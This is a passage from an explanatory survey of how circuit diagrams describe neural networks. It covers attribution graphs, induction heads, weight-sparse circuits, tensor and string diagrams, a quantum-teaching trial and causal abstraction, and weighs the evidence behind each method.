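| Drawing | Node | Arrow | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, 2020 | feature | weight | every input |
| Elhage, 2021 | attention head | product of weight matrices | every text, given the attention shares |
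| Wang, 2022 | attention head | effect of an intervention | one family of sentences |
| Ameisen, 2025 | feature active at one position | contribution | one prompt |

### How to make an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, make a graph in six steps:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a layer of units will output from what goes into it, using only a few features at a time. In their "cross-layer" version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
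2. They swap these features for the model's units and leave the attention heads in place. The result is a replacement model.
3. They choose a prompt, run the original model on it, and add error nodes, as constants, to make up for whatever the features get wrong. They also hold fixed the attention shares and the divisors that keep the activations at a standard size.
4. They draw a node for each active feature, each token, each error and each likely output. The arrow from one node to another is the source's activation times the weight between the two, and the arrows into a feature add up to its input.
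5. They prune the graph, removing the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output.
6. They group similar features by hand into "supernodes", the boxes that readers see in the published diagrams.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

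The small "exclusive or" network makes step 4 concrete. Its two hidden units need no replacement, so we can write down the arrows directly:

| Arrow | Inputs 1 and 0 | Inputs 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 → h1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 → y | 1 | 2 |
| x1 → h2 | not drawn | 1 |
| x2 → h2 | not drawn | 1 |
| bias → h2 | not drawn | -1 |
| h2 → y | not drawn | -2 |
| Output y | 1 | 0 |

With inputs 1 and 0, the unit h2 is inactive, so the graph is just x1 → h1 → y. This graph is correct for that input, but it doesn't show that changing the second input to 1 would bring the output back to 0.

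Pruning matters because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. For one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues compared several settings. Their completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for:

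| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram that fits on a page therefore leaves out a good part of the explanation. Grouping features simplifies the diagram further. On a similar prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the three go into one box. The researchers tried to automate this step by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

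### What the graphs have found

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The main paths in the graph look like this:

```
Dallas ----> Texas ------------+
                               +----> say Austin ----> "Austin"
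capital ---> say a capital ----+
```

They then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", so the two-step route is only part of how the model gets the answer.

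In another graph, for a couplet that ends in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. Only interventions at the line break changed the probability of the final word. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

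These cases are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they were judging their own method.

### How well the replacement matches the model

Without the corrections in step 3, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded cases that the original model got wrong and easy cases, in which it was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on a small set of task-specific prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

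With the corrections, the replacement always gives the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. A better measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. This share was 61% in one example graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how other features changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew quickly over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

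Some interventions are weaker tests than they look. If a graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, because the researchers hold attention fixed and compute the arrow from the same weights that carry the change. Checking whether C weakens too is the real test. Interventions can also match the graph's predictions only roughly. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91.

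### The missing half of the induction head

Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the attribution graph for this is short:

```
"Sally" ----> say "Sally" ----> "Sally"
```

The whole mechanism, as Elhage's algebra describes it for small models, has two more rows:

```
first "Aunt" ---> "previous token was Aunt" ---> key -----+

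+---> attend to "Sally"
second "Aunt" ---------------------------------> query ---+            |

v
"Sally" ---------------------------------------> value ------------> copy ---> "Sally"
```

The graph shows only the bottom row because step 3 takes the attention shares from the original model without explaining them. A reader of the graph would have no reason to expect a different answer if the text had begun with "Uncle Sally". The reader also couldn't derive from the graph that the model continues A B … A with B, which was the second of the five tests for a notation. Ameisen and colleagues say that earlier methods explained this case better.

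The same gap can hide much more than a repeated name. When the model is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

Attention is hard to include because each attention score depends on two positions. If about a hundred features are active at each position, the score is a sum over as many as 10,000 pairs of features. In the induction head, researchers have to find the one kind of pair that matters, "the current token is Aunt" with "the previous token was Aunt", among the rest. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that follow-up work by Kamath and colleagues made progress by scoring such pairs, but that the results are seldom simple because several heads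 share the work. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) puts attention heads and ordinary units into one graph by treating both as lookups of values by key. Its graph recovered two known circuits, including whether each connection runs through a query, a key or a value. Leaving out attention therefore looks like a limit of the 2025 method rather than of circuit diagrams in general.

### Other things a finished graph omits

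Inactive features are missing from the graph, as h2 was in the first graph of the "exclusive or" network. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but by default the graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A researcher who doesn't already suspect which feature is missing would have to search through tens of millions of features.

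Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one case, the model refused a prompt that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would most like to understand unusual prompts like this one.

The words in the boxes are interpretations too, and they can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues had relied on example texts alone when they interpreted one feature as "the sum ends in 5", but it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expected the problem to be much worse for features related to refusal, where no such check exists.

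### Comparison with an electronic schematic

An engineer can use a schematic to calculate what a circuit will do before building it, because each symbol stands for a component that follows a known law. In the voltage divider from the discussion of Lazebnik's radio, a 9-volt battery feeds resistors of 1,000 and 2,000 ohms, and the output is 6 volts. With a 12-volt battery, it would be 8 volts. If the engineer keeps the 9-volt battery but connects another 2,000-ohm resistor in parallel with the existing one, the two act as a single 1,000-ohm resistor, and the output falls to 9 × 1000/(1000 + 1000) = 4.5 volts.

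An attribution graph is more like a record of the currents measured in one circuit on one occasion than a circuit diagram. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) state in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that nobody can compute the model's output from their graphs alone. The arrows show how strongly one node influenced another, but not how the second would respond if the first changed. An unpruned graph made with Ameisen's method comes closer to allowing that computation, because the arrows into each feature add up to its input. But the attention shares and error nodes still come from running the original model, and the published drawing gives no rule for computing the output of a box labelled "Texas" from its inputs.

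Arrows that don't depend on the prompt would help. Ameisen and colleagues can compute a fixed weight between any two features of a transcoder, as Olah did for units. But superposition gives many pairs of features large weights even though they are never active together. Filtering by how often two features are active together removes much of this interference, but it can also remove real connections through which one feature suppresses another. The fixed weights worked best for addition, where they looked only at features active on addition problems. There, the feature "say a number ending in 5" receives input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" across many sums. Ameisen and colleagues want a diagram of "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and say that their graphs fall short of it.

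Bushnaq and colleagues look for such units in the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. They train this decomposition so that only a few of these matrices are necessary for any one input and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

The last condition rules out a useless answer that a weaker condition would allow. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for every training text, gives each piece whatever numbers reproduce the model's output on that text, and adds one more piece so that all the pieces sum to the model's real weights. Each text then needs only one piece, but the pieces are a lookup table and explain nothing. This decomposition fails if unneeded pieces must also be harmless when they stay in, because the pieces for other texts would interfere. The condition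 also lets researchers combine explanations of two prompts into one that covers both.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces often span several attention heads, so the method can describe attention that no single head performs. They also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one piece. But their pieces only partly meet the condition. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces changed the model's predictions by 0.83, where 0 means no change, and a 320-step search changed them by 40.2.

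### Networks that are easier to draw

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network rather than the way its circuits are drawn. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, about 999 out of every 1,000 in the sparsest models. A node in their circuits is one unit, one entry in a query, key or value, or one place where a layer reads or writes an activation. An arrow is any nonzero weight, so arrows again mean what they did in 2020.

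They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node stayed at its average value. At equal overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 arrows:

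```
opening quote ---> "is it a quote?" --------------> key -----+
      |                                                      +---> attend to it
      |            last token ---> constant --> query -------+          |
      |                                                                 v
      +----------> "double (+) or single (-)?" ---> value ----------> copy ---> " or '
```

Unlike an attribution graph, this one shows why the head attends where it does.

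Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a cut-off. With made-up numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, one gives 0.1, and the cut-off might be 0.15. The researchers predicted from this that the model should fail on long lists, since two open brackets among 20 tokens also give 0.1. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the clearest case so far of researchers using a circuit diagram as an engineer uses a schematic, to predict a failure that nobody had observed.

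Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable systems. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the "double or single" signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

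They analysed only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Even these diagrams omit connections. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits differ from what the full model computes. Removing the other nodes can show that a small circuit does the task, but a stricter test is needed to show that the network uses that circuit.

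### Would someone else find the same circuit?

Most work on this question concerns circuits like Wang's, in which researchers score connections between a model's components over many prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the effect of a connection varies so much between prompts that the noise in a common estimate often exceeds the signal. The resulting circuit therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers used.

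Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish two causes of variation in the circuits researchers find. Circuits change when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind, though a better estimation method considerably reduces this variation. They also change when researchers rephrase the prompts, and Wu and colleagues think this is because the model actually uses different circuits for different wordings. If so, a single diagram may not cover a task that people can phrase in many ways. An attribution graph avoids the first problem by describing only one prompt, but the reader then has to guess which other prompts it applies to.

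### Who reads the graphs?

Computing an attribution graph is now quick once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, keeping the 7,500 most influential features. Reading the graph takes far longer, so several teams have tried to automate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters features so that labelling them takes less work. *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes the nodes without human help, on tasks that people had already analysed.

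*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to label the groups. In one graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, an open-ended search found active groups of features related to rivers, although the prompt didn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the features may have been part of a plan. But the labels were based only on examples of text that activate each feature, while a person would also consider the prompt and the neighbouring nodes. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled their addition features when they relied on such examples.

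People other than the inventors use attribution graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. This partly meets the fifth test, on whether outsiders benefit, but there seems to be no published experiment that measures how often people who study a graph correctly predict what the model will do on a new prompt. A good experiment would also include graphs of networks with random weights, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that standard methods find apparently meaningful features and explanations in such networks too. If readers found those graphs just as convincing, they would have learned little from the real ones.

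## What do tensor and string diagrams add to equations?

Physicists have long used diagrams with exact rules for what each box does, which attribution graphs lack. Roger Penrose reportedly used such diagrams as a student in the late 1950s, and several researchers have recently adapted them to neural networks.

### Boxes, wires and sums

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index and a matrix has two. In Penrose's notation, a tensor is a box with one wire for each index. Joining two wires means giving both indices the same value, multiplying the entries, and summing over all the values. A matrix product looks like this:

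```
i ---[ A ]--- j ---[ B ]--- k         sum over j of A(i,j) × B(j,k)
```

The loose ends, i and k, are the indices of the result, so the result is a matrix. If we join those ends too, nothing is left loose and the result is a single number. For a product of square matrices, this number is the trace (tr), the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

```
+---[ A ]---[ B ]---[ C ]---+         +---[ C ]---[ A ]---[ B ]---+
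|                           |    =    |                           |
+---------------------------+         +---------------------------+
```

Sliding C around the loop turns the left drawing into the right one without changing any connection, which proves that tr(ABC) = tr(CAB). Swapping B and C would require cutting wires, and the trace can change. For example, if the only nonzero entries are a 1 in row 1, column 2 of A, a 1 in row 2, column 3 of B, and a 1 in row 3, column 1 of C, then tr(ABC) is 1 but tr(ACB) is 0.

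The proof is just as short with indices. The trace is the sum of A(i,j) × B(j,k) × C(k,i), and we can multiply ordinary numbers in any order. For three matrices, then, the drawing saves little. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, gives an example where it saves more. The formula multiplies ten arrays and sums over thirteen indices, and a reader has to match the letters in pairs to find out what kind of object it produces. The drawing is a ladder:

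```
[A]---[B]---[C]---[D]---[E]
 |     |     |     |     |
[V]---[W]---[X]---[Y]---[Z]
```

The ladder has no loose wires, so the result is a number. The ladder also helps with planning the calculation. Combining the whole top row first gives an array with five loose wires, which has 100,000 entries if each index takes ten values. Working from left to right, one column at a time, never leaves more than three loose wires, or 1,000 entries.

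Penrose's drawings are a special case of string diagrams, in which a box can be any process and a wire any kind of data. As *Beyond Penrose tensor diagrams with the ZX calculus* (2025) explains, such a system needs rules for redrawing and an interpretation that gives each drawing a meaning in ordinary mathematics. Waseem (2024), in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, points out that some algebraic laws then become unnecessary. Write g∘f for "first f, then g" and f⊗g for "f and g side by side". One law of this algebra is (h⊗i)∘(f⊗g) = (h∘f)⊗(i∘g). Both sides give the same drawing:

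```
---[ f ]---[ h ]---
---[ g ]---[ i ]---
```

Someone working with symbols has to remember this law and notice when it applies. Someone working with the drawing never needs it.

### An induction head in boxes

In GPT-2, each position holds 768 activations, and each attention head's queries and keys have 64 numbers. If x is the table of activations at all positions, the score that a head gives to position s when updating position t is, apart from a scaling constant:

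```
t ---[ x ]--- 768 ---[ Q ]--- 64 ---[ K ]--- 768 ---[ x ]--- s
```

The narrow wire in the middle shows that the head compares positions in at most 64 dimensions.

Taylor draws the two-step induction head by putting the earlier head's output where the later head's key matrix reads it. Let V1 and O1 be the earlier head's value and output matrices, and Q2 and K2 the later head's query and key matrices. The later head's score is then:

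```
t --[ x ]--[ Q2 ]--[ K2 ]--[ O1 ]--[ V1 ]--[ x ]--[ shares 1 ]-- s
           |------------- match -------------|
```

Two assumptions simplify the drawing. If the earlier head always attends to the previous token, the box "shares 1" moves every position back by one. If the four matrices marked "match" pass the relevant information through unchanged, a plain wire can replace them. What remains is the inner product of the token at t with the token just before s. In "quick brown fox quick brown", the scores for the last position are:

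| Position s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token at s | quick | brown | fox | quick | brown |
| Token before s | none | quick | brown | fox | quick |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The later head attends most to "fox" and copies it into the prediction, so a reader can derive the behaviour from the mechanism by rule. This was the second of the five tests, and the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" failed it. Anyone can also check the assumptions by multiplying the four matrices of a real model and seeing whether the product resembles a plain wire.

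However, Taylor built this example by hand and expects real induction heads to be messier. Even in a model with two attention layers and nothing else, the path shown here is one of ten kinds of term that contribute to the output, and the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers. The drawing does not show which terms are large, so researchers have to measure them.

Drawing the mechanism did not prevent mistakes either. Taylor's text correctly describes a head that attends to the previous token, but the printed formula and the code make it attend to the next one. The diagram doesn't reveal the error, because a box with two unlabelled wires looks the same whichever end belongs to the query. The numerical check doesn't reveal it, because it uses a sequence that repeats every six tokens, and both versions produce almost the same pattern on such a sequence.

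### Where the redrawing stops

The head still has to turn these scores into attention shares with softmax, the exponential formula given earlier. With a score of 1 for "fox" and 0 for the other four positions, "fox" gets only 40% of the attention. If the weights made its score 10, it would get 99.98%. Rearranging wires cannot show this difference, because the rules for joining and sliding boxes hold only for multilinear operations, in which doubling any one box doubles the result.

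Taylor draws a non-linear step as a bubble around part of the diagram. The reader has to work out everything inside the bubble before applying the function, and boxes cannot slide across its edge. If someone ignores the bubble in the small "exclusive or" network and leaves out max(0, z), the two layers merge into the single formula y = 2 - x1 - x2. This formula is right for three of the four pairs of inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 0.

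Copying activations is also a problem for these diagrams. A head uses the same activations for its queries and its keys, so doubling the activations multiplies the scores by four. Physicists developed much of this notation for quantum physics, which does not allow this kind of copying. Researchers can avoid both difficulties by holding the attention shares fixed, as attribution graphs do, but the diagram then no longer shows why the head attends where it does.

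### A network that is almost multilinear

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, changed the network to suit the notation. Their χ-net has no max(0, z). Each layer copies its input, computes two sets of weighted sums, and multiplies them pairwise. One such product is enough for "exclusive or":

```
y = (x1 + x2) × (2 - x1 - x2)
```

The outputs for the four pairs of inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Copying is the only non-linear step in these layers, and a reader can remove it by drawing each copy as a separate input. A three-layer network then becomes a tree with eight copies of the input at the bottom, and the rules for tensor diagrams apply to the whole tree.

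The researchers used this to find which directions on each wire matter to the network's output. They joined the tree to its mirror image, removed one wire, and calculated how much each direction on that wire contributed. Analysing each box separately had suggested that a wire needed between 83 and 229 directions, but analysing the whole network reduced this to between 2 and 13. They could delete about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy. They also found that the first two layers mostly add features together rather than multiply them, so they could trace the model's representation of each digit back to a recognisable picture.

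The price was some accuracy. The task was to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers:

| Layers | χ-net | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-net is 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate in every row, although the abstract describes the accuracy as equal. The models are also tiny and contain no attention. The method guarantees that deleting directions changes the tree's numbers only slightly, but Dooms and colleagues leave a similar guarantee about the model's errors to future work. Still, this is the best case for using tensor diagrams to study what a network has learned, because the calculation covers every layer at once and doesn't depend on a particular input.

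### Notations for architectures

Other researchers want a better way to describe an architecture, the arrangement of operations that programmers choose before training. The usual formula for attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The formula doesn't specify whether softmax should make the shares of attention add up to 1 for each position that gives attention or for each position that receives it.

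Chiang, Rush and Barak (2021), in *Named Tensor Notation*, propose giving each index, or axis, a name and writing the name next to every operation that uses it:

```
softmax_seq( (Q ·_key K) / sqrt(|key|) ) ·_seq V
```

Here "seq" is the axis of positions that the head can attend to, and "key" is the axis of entries in a query or key. The formula now has only one meaning. *It's All Just Vectorization* (2026) objects that programmers who use named axes have to keep renaming them, and that named axes don't work smoothly with standard Python tools. In a language model, for example, queries and keys come from the same positions, so the programmer has to rename one of the two position axes to compare every position with every other.

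Programmers already use a similar notation in einsum, a command that takes a list of index letters and performs the multiplications and sums they describe. *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) notes that physicists have used the idea for over a century, but that precise accounts of einsum are recent and the earlier ones lacked computer-checked proofs or rules for rewriting expressions. With such rules, people could do more of their calculations by directly manipulating expressions with named axes.

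*Neural Circuit Diagrams* (Abbott, 2024) presents a way of drawing architectures that combines two kinds of diagram. Tensor diagrams show the axes of the data but cannot represent copying or deleting it. Another family of string diagrams can represent copying and deleting but does not show the axes. Abbott's diagrams show both, so a reader can follow the shape of each array and the operations applied to it.

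Abbott cites a study by Edward Raff as evidence that papers need more than equations. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Papers with more equations were harder to reproduce, but this may be because they describe more difficult methods. Raff also did not test whether diagrams would have helped.

A more basic limitation for interpretability is that an architecture diagram looks the same before and after training. It shows where a model could store a record of the previous token, but not whether it does. Taylor's induction head and the χ-net analysis go further by including claims about the numbers in the boxes.

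### Deriving efficient attention

Abbott's notation has produced one substantial calculation. On a graphics processor, arithmetic is fast, but moving data between the large main memory and the small fast memory is slow. A simple attention program writes every score to main memory and then reads it back. For 100,000 tokens, that is up to 10 billion scores per head.

A program can avoid this because softmax works in pieces. Suppose that the exponentials of three scores are 1, 3 and 4, and the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 5:

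| Keys read so far | Total of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|
| first two | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1×10 + 3×20 = 70 |
| all three | 4 + 4 = 8 | 70 + 4×5 = 90 |

The output is 90/8 = 11.25, the same as if the program had computed all the shares first. It only has to remember the two running totals. (Real programs also keep track of the largest score, so that the exponentials don't become too large for the computer.)

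*FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) derives this method from a drawing of attention that also marks which memory holds each array. They relabel the wire for queries to show that the processor can handle groups of queries independently, then relabel the wire for keys to show that keys can arrive a few at a time. The second relabeling is valid only if the operation can be computed in pieces, as softmax followed by a weighted average can. Their theorems state when a chain of operations inherits this property, so that the processor can run the whole chain without writing the scores to main memory. The sizes on the wires also give an estimate of how much data has to move.

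*FlashAttention* (2022) had introduced the algorithm two years earlier, without these diagrams. The key fact that softmax can be computed in pieces comes from algebra, not the notation. Abbott and Zardini add a systematic way to turn a high-level description into an efficient program and predict its speed. *FlashAttention* had called for a similar method, because programmers had to write low-level code by hand for every new variant of attention. Re-deriving a known result is a reasonable first test of a notation, and Dyson's rules for Feynman diagrams passed a similar one. A stronger test would be to derive an algorithm that programmers had missed.

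### From diagram to code

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, uses Penrose's notation to design networks that people should find easier to interpret. Each joining of wires corresponds to one einsum command. For example, the attention scores become:

```
t ---[ q ]--- e ---[ k ]--- p         einsum('te,pe->tp', q, k)
```

The largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model that represents part of its activations as a limited number of active concepts. Barbiero draws its main components, including only one attention head, and translates the drawing into 33 lines of code. The drawing makes it easy to see that information can bypass most operations on its way to the output.

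It also supports a calculation that Barbiero does not mention. The model works out the concepts' combined contribution, subtracts it from the activations, and then adds it back. The subtraction and addition cancel, so in this simplified version the concepts affect the output only if someone changes them in between. That may be deliberate, since it would let a user edit one concept and keep everything else. But someone who saw only a flowchart with a box labelled "concepts" could easily assume that every prediction depends on them.

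Barbiero acknowledges that non-linear functions, masking (which stops a position from attending to later ones) and selecting the most active concepts all need special symbols, and that diagrams of full-size models quickly become unwieldy. Barbiero suggests using a coarser diagram for the whole model and small tensor diagrams for its parts, but reports no test of whether other people design or understand networks better with these diagrams.

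### Teaching quantum theory with string diagrams

There has been a trial of string diagrams with beginners, but in quantum computing. A quantum computer manipulates qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and the standard way to describe what it does is with matrices that double in width and height with every additional qubit. In the ZX-calculus, people draw these matrices as dots of two colours connected by lines. Dots of the same colour merge when they are connected, and two lines between the same pair of differently coloured dots disappear. For example, a CNOT gate flips the second bit if the first is 1, so two in a row should do nothing:

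```
---o---o---       ---o---       -------
   |   |      =      ||     =
---x---x---       ---x---       -------
```

Eight rules are enough to prove every equation between qubit matrices, so in principle students can do without the matrices entirely.

*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 course that taught this notation to British school students aged 16 to 18. From 734 applicants, the researchers randomly selected 75 who spoke fluent English and could commit the time, and later added some from a waiting list. The online course consisted of 16 hours of training over eight weeks. The 54 students who finished it then had three weeks to complete a take-home exam with questions adapted from Oxford postgraduate exams.

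The headline results, which Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025) repeat in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics*, are that 82% passed and 48% earned a distinction. These figures exclude students who failed a simple two-part question meant to identify those who had made little effort. The figures for everyone who finished are lower:

| | All 54 students | After the exclusion |
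|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 (67%) | 82% |
| Distinction | 20 (37%) | 48% |

This result is still impressive for a postgraduate-style exam, given that about four in five students said they had known little or nothing about quantum theory. But the trial had no comparison group and no exam before the course, so it cannot show that students learned more from diagrams than they would have from another method. The students were also volunteers. Bob Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, who helped develop the notation, marked the exams, and Coecke gave significantly higher marks than Kissinger. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

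*Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) describes an earlier proposal to test students who use pictures against their teachers, who use the standard mathematics, and a plan to give school students and Oxford postgraduates the same tasks. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues write that studies with comparison groups are under way, but none seems to have appeared yet.

*Visualization Enhances Problem Solving in multi-Qubit Systems* (Bley, Rexigel and colleagues, 2025) did compare problem solving with and without a visual notation, though it used a different one, which represents qubits as circles. Participants with little experience of quantum physics solved problems better, and with less mental effort, when they had the circles as well as the usual symbols. This supports the idea that a visual notation can help beginners when it is added to symbols rather than replacing them.

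String diagrams suit quantum circuits unusually well because the gates are linear and the rules of the ZX-calculus cover all of them. A language model copies data and applies softmax in every attention layer, so working out what it does would require methods beyond the ZX-calculus.

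## How does causal abstraction define a correct explanation, and is that enough?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a network is true. Its basic idea is to make the same change in the description and in the network, then check that the effects match. This check matters for string diagrams because their rules determine which diagrams are equivalent, but not whether a diagram of an induction head is true of a particular model.

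*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) presents the theory in a form meant for interpretability research. Its main question is when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network's low-level details. The theory is a formalism rather than a notation, since its definitions are the same whether a researcher writes the algorithm as equations, a program or a drawing.

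### Two accounts of one sum

Take a network that adds three numbers in two steps:

```
h1 = x1 + x2
y  = h1 + x3
```

Suppose two researchers cannot read these equations and have to guess what h1 does. One proposes account A, in which h1 holds x1 + x2 and the network then adds x3. The other proposes account B, in which h1 holds x2 + x3 and the network then adds x1. Both accounts give the right output for every input, so comparing outputs cannot show which is correct.

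To state the difference exactly, the theory treats the network and both accounts as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. The researcher has to choose the variables in advance, unlike with factored sets, a formalism from AI alignment theory. In the simplest case, an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For example, setting h1 to 9 during a run on (1, 2, 3) gives y = 9 + 3 = 12.

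The researcher also needs an alignment map, the rule saying which part of the network's activations stands for which variable of the account. In account A, call the partial sum S. The alignment map is simply that the value of h1 is the value of S. The account is correct if intervening and translating can happen in either order:

```
network:   h1 = 3, y = 6   --- set h1 to 9 --->   h1 = 9, y = 12
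                 |                                       |
             translate                               translate
                 v                                       v
account:   S = 3,  y = 6   --- set S to 9 ---->   S = 9,  y = 12
```

As an equation, the condition is:

```
translate( run(network, intervention) ) = run( account, translate(intervention) )
```

It has to hold for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the account. When it does, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes, and some have restated causal abstraction using category theory.

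### Interchange interventions

Most values a researcher could invent for an activation in a large network would never occur in practice, so researchers usually take the replacement value from a run on another input. An interchange intervention copies an internal value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base, two different sources give these results:

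| Source | h1 copied from the source | Network's output | Account A predicts | Account B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 7) | 9 | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 |

The source (4, 5, 7) shows that account B is wrong, but (4, 5, 6) doesn't, because both accounts then predict 12. Their predictions match whenever the difference between the last and first numbers is the same in both inputs, as it is here. A single test may therefore not distinguish a true account from a false one.

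Researchers run many such tests and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tests where the network's output matches the account's prediction. If the base and source are random digits from 0 to 9, account A scores 100% and account B scores 6.7%. Both accounts would score 100% if researchers compared only ordinary outputs.

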